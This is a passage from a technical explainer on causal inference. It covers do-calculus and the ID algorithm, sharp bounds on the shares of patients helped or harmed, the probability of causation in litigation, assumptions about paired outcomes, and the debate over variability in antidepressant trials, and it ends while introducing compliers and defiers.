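When treatment isn't randomised, derivations often start from a causal graph. The graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and a dashed two-headed arrow between variables that share an unrecorded cause. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no such direct effect or shared cause. We write P(y | do(x)) for the distribution of Y when an intervention sets X to x, and P(y | x) for the distribution of Y among those who already have X = x.

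Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting such expressions. Each rule applies only if Y and Z are independent, given X and W, in a graph with certain arrows deleted.

1. We can add or drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if the independence holds after we delete the arrows into X.
2. We can exchange doing for seeing: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if it holds after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
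3. We can add or drop an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if it holds after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows into Z (except into any part of Z that affects W).

To see the rules at work, suppose that doctors, not a coin, decide who gets the drug in the running example, and that they decide only on the basis of how severe the disease is. Call severity Z. It affects both treatment and recovery, and there are no hidden common causes. Then:

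P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The first line uses ordinary probability. The second uses rule 3, because the drug can't change how ill patients were before they took it. The third uses rule 2, because among equally ill patients only the drug's effect connects treatment with recovery.

Say that half of patients have mild disease, with recovery rates of 60% if treated and 36% if untreated. The other half have severe disease, with rates of 38% and 6%. Doctors treat 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. A direct comparison then shows 42.4% of treated patients recovering against 30% of untreated ones, a gap of only 12.4 points. The formula averages the rates over the whole population and gives 49% and 21%, as in the trial. Any two models with this graph and these data must agree on those figures, because every term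 in the last line comes from the data. (Both treatments do have to occur at each level of severity, or some of the terms would be undefined.)

Failing to find a derivation doesn't prove that none exists, either. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss the "napkin" graph, in which W affects Z, Z affects X and X affects Y, while hidden causes connect W with both X and Y. No choice of variables to adjust for gives the effect of X on Y. Pearl recalled trying "all my favorite shortcuts" without success until Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus, which produced a formula for the effect in a few lines.

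Shpitser and Pearl's ID algorithm replaces inspiration with a fixed procedure. It takes a graph and a causal effect, discards variables with no bearing on the outcome, splits the rest into groups connected by hidden common causes, and tries to solve each group separately. It then returns either a formula or a piece of the graph called a hedge.

Given a hedge, one can construct two models. In one, each variable records whether the sum of its inputs is odd or even. In the other, some variables leave some of their inputs out of the sum. Shpitser and Pearl prove that the two models produce the same observational data but respond differently to the intervention.

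In the simplest hedge, a treatment affects an outcome and shares a hidden cause with it. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that have this graph and produce identical observational data. If everyone received the treatment, the outcome would occur in 62.5% of people under one model and 25% under the other.

Shpitser and Pearl also prove that the ID algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever the graph and the observational data determine the effect. The do-calculus is complete in the same sense, because its three rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive every identifiable effect. So for these questions, a hedge means that no other method can find a formula either.

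This guarantee holds only if the graph is correct. If the analyst has left out a hidden common cause, the algorithm may return a formula that follows from the graph but doesn't give the true effect. Completeness also assumes that the functions in the model can take any shape. Someone who assumes that all effects are linear may get an estimate even where the algorithm finds a hedge, but that estimate depends on linearity.

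Shpitser and Pearl also give an algorithm for counterfactuals, ID*, which takes as input the graph and the results of every possible experiment. It fails on the probability of harm in the running trial because Y(1) and Y(0) depend on the same background variables but require different values of X, and no single experiment can set X to both.

### Changing the data source

"Not identified" always means not identified from a particular kind of data. In another pair of models from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the people who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. In the first model, the treatment has no effect. In the second, a quarter of patients would recover only if treated, but none of those patients take it. Observational data can't distinguish the models, however many patients we watch. A randomised trial could, because 50% of treated patients would recover under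 the first model and 75% under the second.

Before assigning treatments at random, researchers can sometimes also record which treatment each patient would have chosen. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim discuss a procedure called counterfactual randomisation, which can measure how people who would naturally choose one treatment fare under another. So experiments can answer some questions at the level of imagining. But Yang and Bareinboim also state that no randomised experiment can measure the probability of benefit.

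That limit applies to experiments in which each person receives one treatment. A repeated trial of the kind Senn recommends for headaches could identify the share of patients harmed, if each patient's response type stays the same from one episode to the next. If each patient had one treated and one untreated episode, no patients would recover only in the untreated episode under model A, while 21% would under model B.

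They would do so only because we assumed that response types are stable. If each patient instead gets a new type at random in each episode, 10.7% of patients (0.21 × 0.51) will recover only in the untreated episode under *both* models. Repeating each treatment partly checks for stability, because a patient with a fixed type would have the same outcome every time they went untreated.

A mechanism that changes at random between uses defeats any number of ordinary experiments, but not every physically possible one. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, study a device that turns an input X into an output Y. On each use, the device applies one of four functions at random, which correspond to the four response types. Ordinary inputs of 0 and 1 reveal the same two sums as the running trial does. If the device can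 operate on quantum systems, however, an experimenter can feed it an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and then measure the input and output jointly. One result of that measurement occurs with probability

helped + ¼ (always + never)

This is the missing equation. Its value is 46% under model A and 56.5% under model B, so repeating the measurement would identify all four shares. Nobody can put a patient into a superposition of treated and untreated, so the result has no use in medicine. But it shows that even the claim that no experiment could reveal the pairing depends on which experiments we allow.

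The quantum advantage has limits when variables have more than two values. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that their method then identifies the joint distribution of any two potential outcomes, but separate queries to the device can leave the joint distribution of three or more undetermined.

Computer programs are easier to experiment on than patients because we can rerun them and change only one input. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, use this to turn the two-model test into a procedure for choosing experiments. They start with candidate models that all fit the observations, find an intervention on which two of them disagree, perform it on the real system, and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until no permitted intervention within a cost limit can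 separate the remaining candidates.

Several models may remain, but they all agree on every permitted intervention within the limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, they agree with it too. Here, failing to find a disagreement proves that there is none, because the search covers the entire candidate set. For continuous variables that set is infinite, and Khanzadeh and colleagues use an optimisation method that checks all of it, up to a small tolerance.

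They tested the procedure on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on the digits' shapes for 26% of the edits, the same rate at which labels based on colour differed from those based on shape. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

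The certificates are worthless if the true model was not among the candidates, and the procedure may not reveal that it was missing. In some tests, a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate model relied on, which could void certificates about that unit without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues then tried twenty more interventions, chosen at random, which refuted 69% of those certificates.

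## Working out the range of answers the data allow

In our example trial, the share harmed could be anything from zero to 21%. We found this identified range by writing out every model that fits the data, which was easy with only four response types, but other problems need more general methods. It is best to compute the range before assuming anything about how outcomes pair up, so that we can see how much any later assumption narrows it.

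### Two yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose 70% of the passengers on a train have a suitcase and 60% have a coat. At most 60% can have both, because only 60% have a coat. At least 30% must have both, because 70% and 60% add up to 130%, and the extra 30% can only be people we counted twice. In general, if two events have probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who worked on them in the 1930s. A patient benefits from the drug if they would recover with it (probability 0.49) and would not recover without it (0.79). A patient is harmed if they would fail to recover with it (0.51) and would recover without it (0.21). So:

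0.49 + 0.79 − 1 = 0.28 ≤ P(benefit) ≤ 0.49

0 ≤ P(harm) ≤ 0.21

We can't tighten these bounds, because model A reaches the lower end of both ranges and model B reaches the upper end of both. Statisticians call such bounds sharp.

The two ranges are linked because benefit minus harm is always 28 points. A drug company that advertised "up to 49% benefit, and possibly no harm" would be combining numbers from two different models.

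Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the same quantity for changes to websites and social programmes. If half of users click on a page before a redesign and half click after it, the average effect is zero, but the redesign could have stopped anywhere from none to half of the users from clicking. One of Kallus's proofs also shows that the width of the range for harm is the smallest of four numbers, the success and failure rates under each treatment. In the running trial these are 49%, 51%, 21% and 79%, so the width is 21 points.

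### The probability of causation

A patient who took the drug and recovered may want to know whether the drug was responsible. The probability of causation is the share of such patients who would not have recovered without it. Because a coin decided who was treated, the treated group has the same mix of response types as everyone else, so

P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1) = P(benefit) / P(Y(1) = 1)

Dividing the range for benefit by 0.49 gives a probability of causation between 57% and 100%.

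Courts deal with the same quantity when someone sues over an illness. The "treatment" is an exposure, such as smoking or a drug with side effects, and the outcome is the disease. In many civil cases the claimant must show that the exposure was more likely than not the cause. Epidemiologists can supply the relative risk (RR), the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. As *The Probability of Causation* (2017) describes, lawyers and experts often assert that a relative risk above 2 is enough to prove the case.

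The Fréchet bounds show why this works. Write p₁ and p₀ for the two disease rates. The share of people whom the exposure makes ill is at least p₁ − p₀, so the probability of causation is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

The quantity 1 − 1/RR exceeds one half whenever the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the rule based on this threshold a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because 1 − 1/RR is only the lower end of the range for the probability of causation. They also stress that the rule requires the absence of confounding.

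With a relative risk below 2, a court can't be sure that the probability of causation exceeds 50%, but it can't conclude that the probability is below 50% either. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) credits James Robins and Sander Greenland with making the second point in 1989. Suppose 3% of exposed people and 2% of unexposed people get the disease, for a relative risk of 1.5. The lower end of the range is then 33%, but the upper end is still 100%, which would be the true value if the exposure caused the disease in 3% of people and prevented it in a different 2%. This is hard to believe of tobacco and lung cancer, but because of what we know about tobacco, not because of the two rates.

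The difference matters when there is other evidence. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, argues that a relative risk below 2 on its own leaves open whether causation is more likely than not. A court can still combine the relative risk with other evidence about the claimant. The comment also says that the doubling rule applies only if the claimant resembles the people in the study.

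The upper end falls below 100% only if the two rates add up to more than 100%. In Senn's headache example, 60% of people were pain-free after paracetamol and 50% after a placebo. For someone whose headache went away after paracetamol, the probability that the drug was responsible is between 17% and 83%.

Timing complicates the legal question further because courts also count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. In one pair, the exposed person dies during the study and the twin dies later, but before the study ends. The other pair survives. One person in each group has died by the end, so the relative risk is 1, even though the exposure hastened the exposed person's death. The Fréchet bounds apply to whatever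 outcome the analyst has defined, and dying by the end of the study is a different outcome from dying earlier than one would have without the exposure.

### Continuous outcomes

For outcomes such as blood pressure or exam scores, the range can be much wider than an analyst would guess from comparing the two groups. Suppose that in a trial where higher scores are better, untreated scores have a mean of 50 and treated scores have a mean of 55, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. We want to know what share of people would score lower with treatment than without it.

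Analysts commonly assume that the pairs (Y(0), Y(1)) follow a bivariate normal distribution with some correlation r. The individual effect is then also normal. Its mean is 5 and its variance is

100 + 100 − 2r × 100 = 200(1 − r)

so the share harmed is

P(Y(1) − Y(0) < 0) = Φ(−5 / √(200(1 − r)))

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of individual effects | Share harmed |
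|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 36% |
| −1 | 20 | 40% |

The 40% limit depends on the pairs being bivariate normal, which we cannot check from the trial data. "Between 0% and 40%" is therefore the range allowed by the data and this assumption together, not by the data alone.

To find the limit without that assumption, pick any threshold t. Anyone who would score at most t untreated and above t treated has gained from treatment. By the Fréchet lower bound, the share of such people is at least

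P(Y(0) ≤ t) + P(Y(1) > t) − 1 = F₀(t) − F₁(t)

where F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distribution functions of the untreated and treated scores. The share harmed therefore can't exceed 1 − (F₀(t) − F₁(t)). This holds for every t, so we choose the one that gives the lowest limit, which is halfway between the two means, at 52.5. About 59.9% of untreated scores and 40.1% of treated scores fall below 52.5. At least 19.7% of people must therefore gain from treatment, and at most 80.3% can lose.

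This is the Makarov bound, which G. D. Makarov published in the early 1980s and Kallus restates for treatment effects. The lower end of the range is zero, since everyone might gain 5 points.

The 80% is attainable. Suppose that the 19.7% of people who would do worst untreated become the 19.7% who do best under treatment, in any order. Everyone else stays in the same order and fills the places below them, so each scores lower than they would have untreated. The people who move to the top gain 33 points on average, the other 80% lose about 2 points on average, and the treated and untreated scores are both normally distributed.

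The same method works for losses larger than two points. Up to 62% of people could lose more than 5 points, under a different pairing that still gives an average gain of 5. Hand's paradox, in which a treatment with a better average makes most people worse off, can occur only when the two means are less than 1.35 standard deviations apart, because beyond that distance the Makarov limit on the share harmed falls below one half.

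Economists ran into this problem with a large US experiment that randomly offered some applicants job training under the Job Training Partnership Act. In *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) analysed the earnings and employment of adult women in the experiment. They explain that even an ideal experiment determines the average impact but generally not the median impact or the distribution of impacts. If training has the same effect on everybody, as the conventional economic model assumes, the average is enough to answer every question. When they allowed the effect to differ between people, the data were consistent with a wide variety of distributions of impacts.

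Heckman, Smith and Clements found evidence in the published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (1997), that responses to training differ, but they judged the classical probability inequalities not very informative about how. The 1994 paper reports that plausible distributions of impacts required strong positive dependence between the two outcomes, meaning that women who would earn more without training would also tend to earn more with it.

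The example above shows why weaker dependence can look implausible. At a correlation of −1, individual effects have a standard deviation of 20, so with a treatment that raises the average by 5 points, one person in twenty would either gain more than 44 points or lose more than 34. Few people would believe that of a training course. This is a sensible reason to narrow the range, provided readers can see that the economists made this judgement and that a larger experiment would not have produced it.

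### How covariates narrow the range

Covariates, the characteristics that researchers record before treatment, can narrow the range without any assumption about pairing. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the running trial into two equal groups. We apply the Fréchet bounds within each group and average the results.

| Blood test | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
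|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 94% | 30% | 0% | 6% |
| Negative | 4% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| Everyone | 49% | 21% | 4% | 9% |

The overall recovery rates are the same as before, but the range for harm has shrunk from 0–21% to 4–9%. Treatment lowers recovery by 8 points among patients who test negative, so it must harm at least 8% of them. Among those who test positive, only 6% fail to recover with treatment, so it harms at most 6% of them.

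A covariate can predict recovery well without narrowing the range of possible harm. Earlier we divided the same patients by severity. Recovery rates were 60% with treatment and 36% without it for mild disease, and 38% and 6% for severe disease. The upper limits on harm are 36% and 6%, which average to 21%, and the lower limits are both zero, so the range is still 0 to 21%.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn show that the range narrows if the treatment helps on average in some groups and hurts in others, or if the two recovery rates total more than 100% in some groups and less in others. The blood test meets both conditions and severity meets neither. The range shrinks to a single number only if every group has at least one treatment whose outcome is certain. In a simulation by Kallus, the range narrowed from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the covariates predicted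 the outcomes better.

Narrower bounds for a population don't always help a particular patient. For a treated patient who recovered and whose test result we don't know, the blood test narrows the probability of causation from 57–100% to 65–76%. Learning that the result was positive narrows the range to 68–74%, but learning that it was negative widens it to 0–100%, because treatment lowers the recovery rate among patients who test negative and few of those treated recover. This is one reason a court needs to ask whether a claimant resembles the people in the study. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses covariates to derive bounds of this kind and finds them narrower than Tian and Pearl's.

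Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that assigned unemployed people to standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they had a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a government might make the switch, particularly if it also saved money. The switch harms anyone who would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling.

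Without covariates, the lower limit on the share harmed was zero. With covariates recorded before the experiment, both the limit and the lower end of its confidence interval were above zero. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. So the covariates, though "somewhat uninformative" in Kallus's words, were enough to show that each of these changes must have kept some people from getting a job within six months.

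With so many characteristics available, an analyst could find a group that appears to do badly just by chance. Kallus guards against this by choosing the groups with one part of the data and measuring the effects in another. A poor choice of groups then makes the lower limit too low, which is a safe error when the aim is to demonstrate harm. The method still can't identify the people who were harmed, because some members of a group with a negative average effect may have benefited.

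### Letting a computer find the ends

We could derive these bounds by hand because the problems were small, but for larger ones a computer can search all the models that fit. In the running trial, the task is to find the smallest and largest possible share harmed, given that the shares of the four response types must match the two recovery rates, add up to 1 and never fall below zero. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity of interest and the constraints are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The solutions to such constraints form a shape with flat sides, and a linear quantity always reaches its highest and lowest values at corners. Here the shape is a line segment with model A at one end and model B at the other.

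In a 1995 thesis, Alexander Balke described a program that does this with symbols instead of numbers, so its formulas work for any trial. The program lists the corners of a related "dual" problem, and each corner gives one candidate for the bound. The Fréchet lower bound, max(0, a + b − 1), is the larger of two candidates. Tian and Pearl used Balke's program on a problem with eight unknown shares and data from both a trial and a survey of people who chose their own treatment. The resulting formulas had up to four candidates. The bounds are sharp because the program searches every model that satisfies the constraints.

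More recent software, such as the R package causaloptim, lets a user draw a causal graph and derives the bounds from it. But the number of unknowns can grow quickly, and four treatments with five possible outcomes already give 625 response types. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) makes the search unnecessary for some of these problems by proving formulas that work for any number of treatments and outcomes. One formula bounds the share of people who took a particular treatment, had a particular outcome, and would have had specified outcomes under several other treatments.

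Linear programming is also useful for outcomes with ordered levels, such as degrees of disability. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Inequality in treatment benefits*, used it to ask whether a treatment helps many patients or only a few. On a seven-level scale, a patient's outcomes with and without treatment can form 49 possible pairs, but the trial provides only the share of patients at each level in each arm. Their method also lets researchers rule out certain pairs, for example by assuming that nobody is harmed. They prove that when pairs are ruled out, inserting the observed shares directly into the program can give wrong bounds even in very large samples, and they provide an estimator that avoids this problem.

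A companion paper, *Constructing a Confidence Interval for the Fraction Who Benefit from Treatment* (2017), applies a related method to CLEAR III, a randomised trial in 500 patients of a treatment to dissolve clots after severe bleeding in the brain. The 95% confidence intervals for the share who benefit were:

| Outcome | After 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1% to 18% | 5% to 34% |
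| Disability | 0% to 64% | 3% to 86% |

The intervals are fairly informative for deaths. The treatment prevented death within 180 days in at least 5% of patients and at most about a third. For disability after 180 days, the trial data are compatible with the treatment benefiting anywhere from almost nobody to almost everybody. Survival can improve in only one way, from dying to surviving, whereas a patient can move up a disability scale by one step or several, and the trial doesn't show which patients moved.

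These intervals are wider than the identified ranges because they also allow for sampling error, which is harder to calculate here than for an average. If a treatment has no average effect on a yes-or-no outcome, the true lower limit on benefit is zero. The estimate will be zero in about half of all trials and positive in the rest, so it will be too high on average. The usual bootstrap, which resamples the data to gauge the error, can fail in this case. Huang and colleagues instead tested each share from 0% to 100% in one-point steps and kept those they could not reject.

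### What a wide range is good for

The economist Charles Manski, who developed this approach from about 1990 under the name partial identification, began with a simpler problem. Suppose we know nothing about how doctors choose whom to treat. In the earlier example, where they chose by severity, half of all patients got the drug. Of those, 42.4% recovered, compared with 30% of the untreated patients. So 21.2% of all patients took the drug and recovered. Anywhere from none to all of the untreated half might have recovered with the drug, so the recovery rate if everyone took it lies between 21.2% and 71.2%. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody took it lies between 15% and 65%.

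The average effect is therefore somewhere between −44 and +56 points. With a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. So without assumptions about who gets treated, observational data can't show whether a drug helps more people than it harms.

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An analyst can therefore start with the widest range and add assumptions one at a time. In the example, assuming that doctors chose based only on recorded severity narrows a range of 100 points to a single number, 28. Readers who doubt that assumption can see that the range without it is still 100 points.

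Whether a range is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. A range as wide as 3% to 86% is sometimes useless, though a single number in its place would owe its precision to the assumptions. If a regulator would reject the drug in the running trial only if it harmed more than a quarter of patients, a range of 0–21% is enough to decide, however the outcomes pair up. If the limit is 10%, the trial can't settle the question, and neither could another trial of the same design with a million patients. The money would be better spent looking for something like the blood test.

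## Assumptions about paired outcomes that turn a range into a number

Studies often report a single figure for harm without measuring anything as informative as the blood test. Such a figure depends on an assumption about how each patient's two outcomes pair up. The table shows what three such assumptions imply for the running trial, where the recovery rate is p₁ = 0.49 with treatment and p₀ = 0.21 without it.

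| Assumption | Helped | Harmed | Correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | p₁ − p₀ = 28% | 0% | 0.53 |
| Independence | p₁(1 − p₀) = 38.7% | p₀(1 − p₁) = 10.7% | 0 |
| Most negative dependence | min(p₁, 1 − p₀) = 49% | min(p₀, 1 − p₁) = 21% | −0.51 |

All three match the trial's recovery rates exactly.

Monotonicity here means the drug harms nobody. Everyone who would recover untreated also recovers with treatment, so the 28-point difference is the share helped. This sort of assumption is easy to believe about a free bus ticket to a clinic, which is unlikely to stop anyone from going, but harder to believe about blood thinners, which can cause strokes from bleeding while preventing strokes from clots.

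Independence means that knowing how a patient would fare untreated doesn't help predict how they would fare with treatment. That might be reasonable if every patient had the same chances and their outcomes with and without treatment depended on separate luck. But very sick patients usually do worse either way.

The answer also depends on whether we assume independence across all patients or separately for mild and severe disease, so two analysts who both say they assumed independence could report different results. If we assume it separately, using the recovery rates from the earlier example, the drug harms 14.4% of mild cases (0.36 × 0.40) and 3.7% of severe ones (0.06 × 0.62), which averages to 9.1% instead of 10.7%.

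Under the most negative dependence, nobody in the example trial recovers both with and without the drug. Something like this could happen in a comparison of two antibiotics, if each killed a strain that the other didn't. It is implausible when a drug is compared with no treatment, because the drug would have to prevent every recovery that would have happened without it. Analysts mostly use this assumption as a worst case.

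Other data can sometimes rule these assumptions out. With the blood test, the share harmed had to be between 4% and 9%, which excludes all three answers in the table. Assuming independence *within* each blood-test group gives 6.7%, which is in the range, but many other answers are too.

Analysts can also choose an amount of dependence between these extremes. One option Wu and Wang list is a copula model, which uses a function called a copula to combine two marginal distributions into a joint one. A trial that treats each patient once can't show which copula is right.

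### Constant effects and preserved ranks

For continuous outcomes, the simplest assumption is that treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount:

Y(1) = Y(0) + c

In the earlier example of scores with means of 50 and 55 and equal spreads, a constant effect would mean that everyone gains 5 points. A constant effect is impossible in the running trial, because no patient's effect can be 0.28.

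Whether an effect is constant depends on the scale used to measure it. If a drug takes 10 pounds off everyone, a 200-pound person loses 5% of their weight and a 300-pound person loses 3.3%. If it takes 5% off everyone, the same two people lose 10 and 15 pounds. Among people of different weights, the effect can't be constant in both pounds and percent, so an analyst who assumes a constant effect also has to justify the choice of scale.

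Rank preservation is a weaker assumption that doesn't depend on the scale. It lets effects vary but keeps people in the same order, so someone at the 30th percentile without treatment would also be at the 30th percentile with it:

Y(1) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(Y(0)))

F₀ converts a person's untreated outcome to a percentile, and F₁⁻¹ gives the treated outcome at that percentile. Assuming that each person's percentile is the same with and without treatment determines their missing outcome exactly. Some neural causal models build in this assumption by using monotone equations.

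Preserving ranks doesn't mean that nobody gets hurt. Suppose that treated scores still have a mean of 55 but a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10. The effect on someone who would score y untreated is then

5 + 0.5(y − 50)

which is negative for anyone who would score below 40 untreated. That is 16% of people.

Rank preservation is fairly plausible when a treatment has a small effect on a stable trait, as when a drug slightly lowers body weight. It is less plausible if the drug works only in people with a particular gene, because they would overtake others without it. We can partly check the assumption by comparing the top tenth of the treated arm with the top tenth of the untreated arm. If treatment preserves ranks, the two groups should be similar in age, sex and anything else researchers recorded beforehand. A clear difference refutes the assumption, but a match doesn't establish it,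 because people with the same recorded characteristics could still have swapped places.

### Tests that can refute an assumption but not confirm it

The blood test results rule out monotonicity, because the drug lowers the recovery rate among patients who test negative. When the same patients are divided by severity, the drug doesn't lower the recovery rate in any group, but that doesn't confirm monotonicity, since the drug could still harm up to 21% of patients.

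Some researchers assume monotonicity only for averages. In *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials*, Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz (2026) apply such an assumption to a trial of silver diamine fluoride, a treatment for tooth decay, in New York schoolchildren. After two years, decay had stopped in 56% of children who got the treatment and 46% of those who got the usual sealants. None of the children knew which they had received, so the trial did not measure what the effect would be if they did know.

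Without further assumptions, the new treatment's average effect when children know which treatment they received could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. Amador and colleagues then consider the assumption that the new treatment does at least as well as sealants on average, whether or not children know. This narrows the range to between 0 and 100 points. A worse result for the new treatment in the trial would have refuted the assumption. Children given the new treatment did better, but this provides no information about children who know their treatment, so the lower limit of zero comes entirely from the assumption.

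To test for a constant effect, researchers compare how spread out the outcomes are in the two arms. Write τ for the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0). Then

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(τ) + 2 Cov(Y(0), τ)

If τ is the same for everyone, the last two terms are zero and the arms have equal variances. Unequal variances therefore rule out a constant effect on that scale. For example, a drug that takes 5% off everyone's weight reduces the standard deviation in pounds by 5% but leaves the spread of log weights unchanged.

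Equal variances don't prove that the effect is constant, because the last two terms can cancel. Suppose a drug raises recovery from 40% to 60%. The variance is 0.24 in both arms (0.4 × 0.6), but the effect can't be constant, because an average effect of 20 points means the drug helps some patients but not others.

*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that dropout or the properties of the measuring scale can also make one arm more variable, and recommends treating a difference in spread as screening evidence. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* (2024) notes that the usual significance test for a ratio of variances assumes normally distributed outcomes.

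### The dispute over antidepressants

On average, antidepressants reduce symptoms by about 2 points more than a placebo on the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 52. Many doctors believe that some patients benefit much more than this small average. Several research groups looked for evidence of this by comparing the spread of outcomes on drug and placebo, using overlapping subsets of a dataset of 522 trials.

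In *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) analysed 222 trials with 61,144 patients. They calculated the variability ratio, which is the standard deviation of outcomes on the drug divided by the standard deviation on placebo. The ratio was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score. They concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient.

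Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, found a ratio of 1.00 in 169 trials, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.02. They also worked out how much individual effects could vary if the ratio were 1.02. The answer depends on the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and the additional effect of the drug:

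| Correlation | Largest standard deviation of effects | Patients who gain over 7 points | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 0.1% | about 10% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 points | 22% | 38% |
| −1 | 15.5 points | 37% | 45% |

The last two columns assume that the effects are normally distributed around an average of 2 points. The shares harmed follow from the same assumption, although Volkmann and colleagues do not list them.

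So the same ratio could come from a drug that has nearly the same effect on everyone or from one that harms almost half of patients. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that effects can vary even when the variances of the outcomes are equal, but they consider the correlation this would require unlikely. Munkholm and colleagues point out that the variances are equal only if the covariance between the placebo outcome and the effect is exactly minus half the variance of the effect.

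That does sound like a coincidence, but we should expect some negative correlation, because patients who would get much better on placebo have less room to improve further on a drug. Volkmann and colleagues argue that a ratio near 1 makes a nearly constant effect more probable. This is fair, since varying effects could have produced a different ratio, but how much more probable depends on how plausible we found the negative correlation beforehand. The agreement between the research groups doesn't help us judge this, because they all compared spreads in much the same trials.

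In June 2020, *JAMA Psychiatry* retracted a meta-analysis that used a different measure. *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants*, which the journal had published that February, pooled 87 trials and reported 14% more variability on antidepressants than on placebo, according to an NHS summary. In the retraction notice, quoted by the advocacy website Mad in America, the editors blamed "an incorrect analysis (coefficient of variation ratios)".

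The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It can be a sensible measure when the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, but Volkmann and colleagues found that in these trials a 10% higher mean went with only about a 1% higher standard deviation.

Figures from a simulation by Munkholm and colleagues illustrate the problem. Patients start at an average of 25 points and end at 12.5 on the drug and 14.5 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8 in both arms. The coefficient of variation for final scores is then 16% higher on the drug, simply because the mean is lower. For improvement, the means are 12.5 and 10.5, so if the standard deviations are again equal, the coefficient is 16% lower on the drug. Volkmann and colleagues found a similar reduction, 18%, when they applied this measure to changes in score.

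A replacement paper, also called *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants* (2021), estimated the relation between mean and spread from the data. In 91 trials with 18,965 patients, outcomes were 2% more variable on the drug, with an interval from 1% less to 5% more. The paper calculates that this result is compatible with a standard deviation of up to 16.1 points in individual effects.

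*Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) describes two analyses of the same 17,202 patients in antipsychotic research that reached opposite conclusions. The first assumed that placebo and treatment effects are positively correlated, and found that response varied less on the drugs than on placebo. The second assumed a negative correlation, which the researchers supported with patient-level and study-level data, and found that response varied more on the drugs. Volkmann and colleagues warn that a correlation across trials can have the opposite sign from the correlation across patients. The correlation across patients can't be calculated from an ordinary trial, because no patient has both a drug outcome and a placebo outcome.

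Comparing entire distributions can reveal differences that a comparison of spreads misses. In *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*, Siegel, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at the drug company Sumitomo Pharma, used this approach and found evidence of varying effects in a trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine (p = 0.034). That evidence is fairly weak because they tested many trials, though they also found varying effects in two separate trials of another drug for binge eating. Finding distributions with the same shape still wouldn't show that the effect is constant, because the outcomes could be paired in many ways.

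### People who ignore their assignment

Monotonicity has another common use in trials where some people don't do what the coin toss tells them to. Here it concerns whether people take the treatment, not whether the treatment works. Suppose that half of the patients in a new trial are told to take a drug and half are told not to:

| | Took it, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Did not take it, recovered | Did not take it, did not recover |
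|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to take it | 36% | 44% | 6% | 14% |
| Told not to | 5% | 5% | 23% | 67% |

Patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, so comparing those who did with those who didn't would be unfair. We can instead sort patients by what they would do under each instruction. Compliers follow either instruction, always-takers take the drug regardless, never-takers refuse it regardless, and defiers do the opposite of what they are told.

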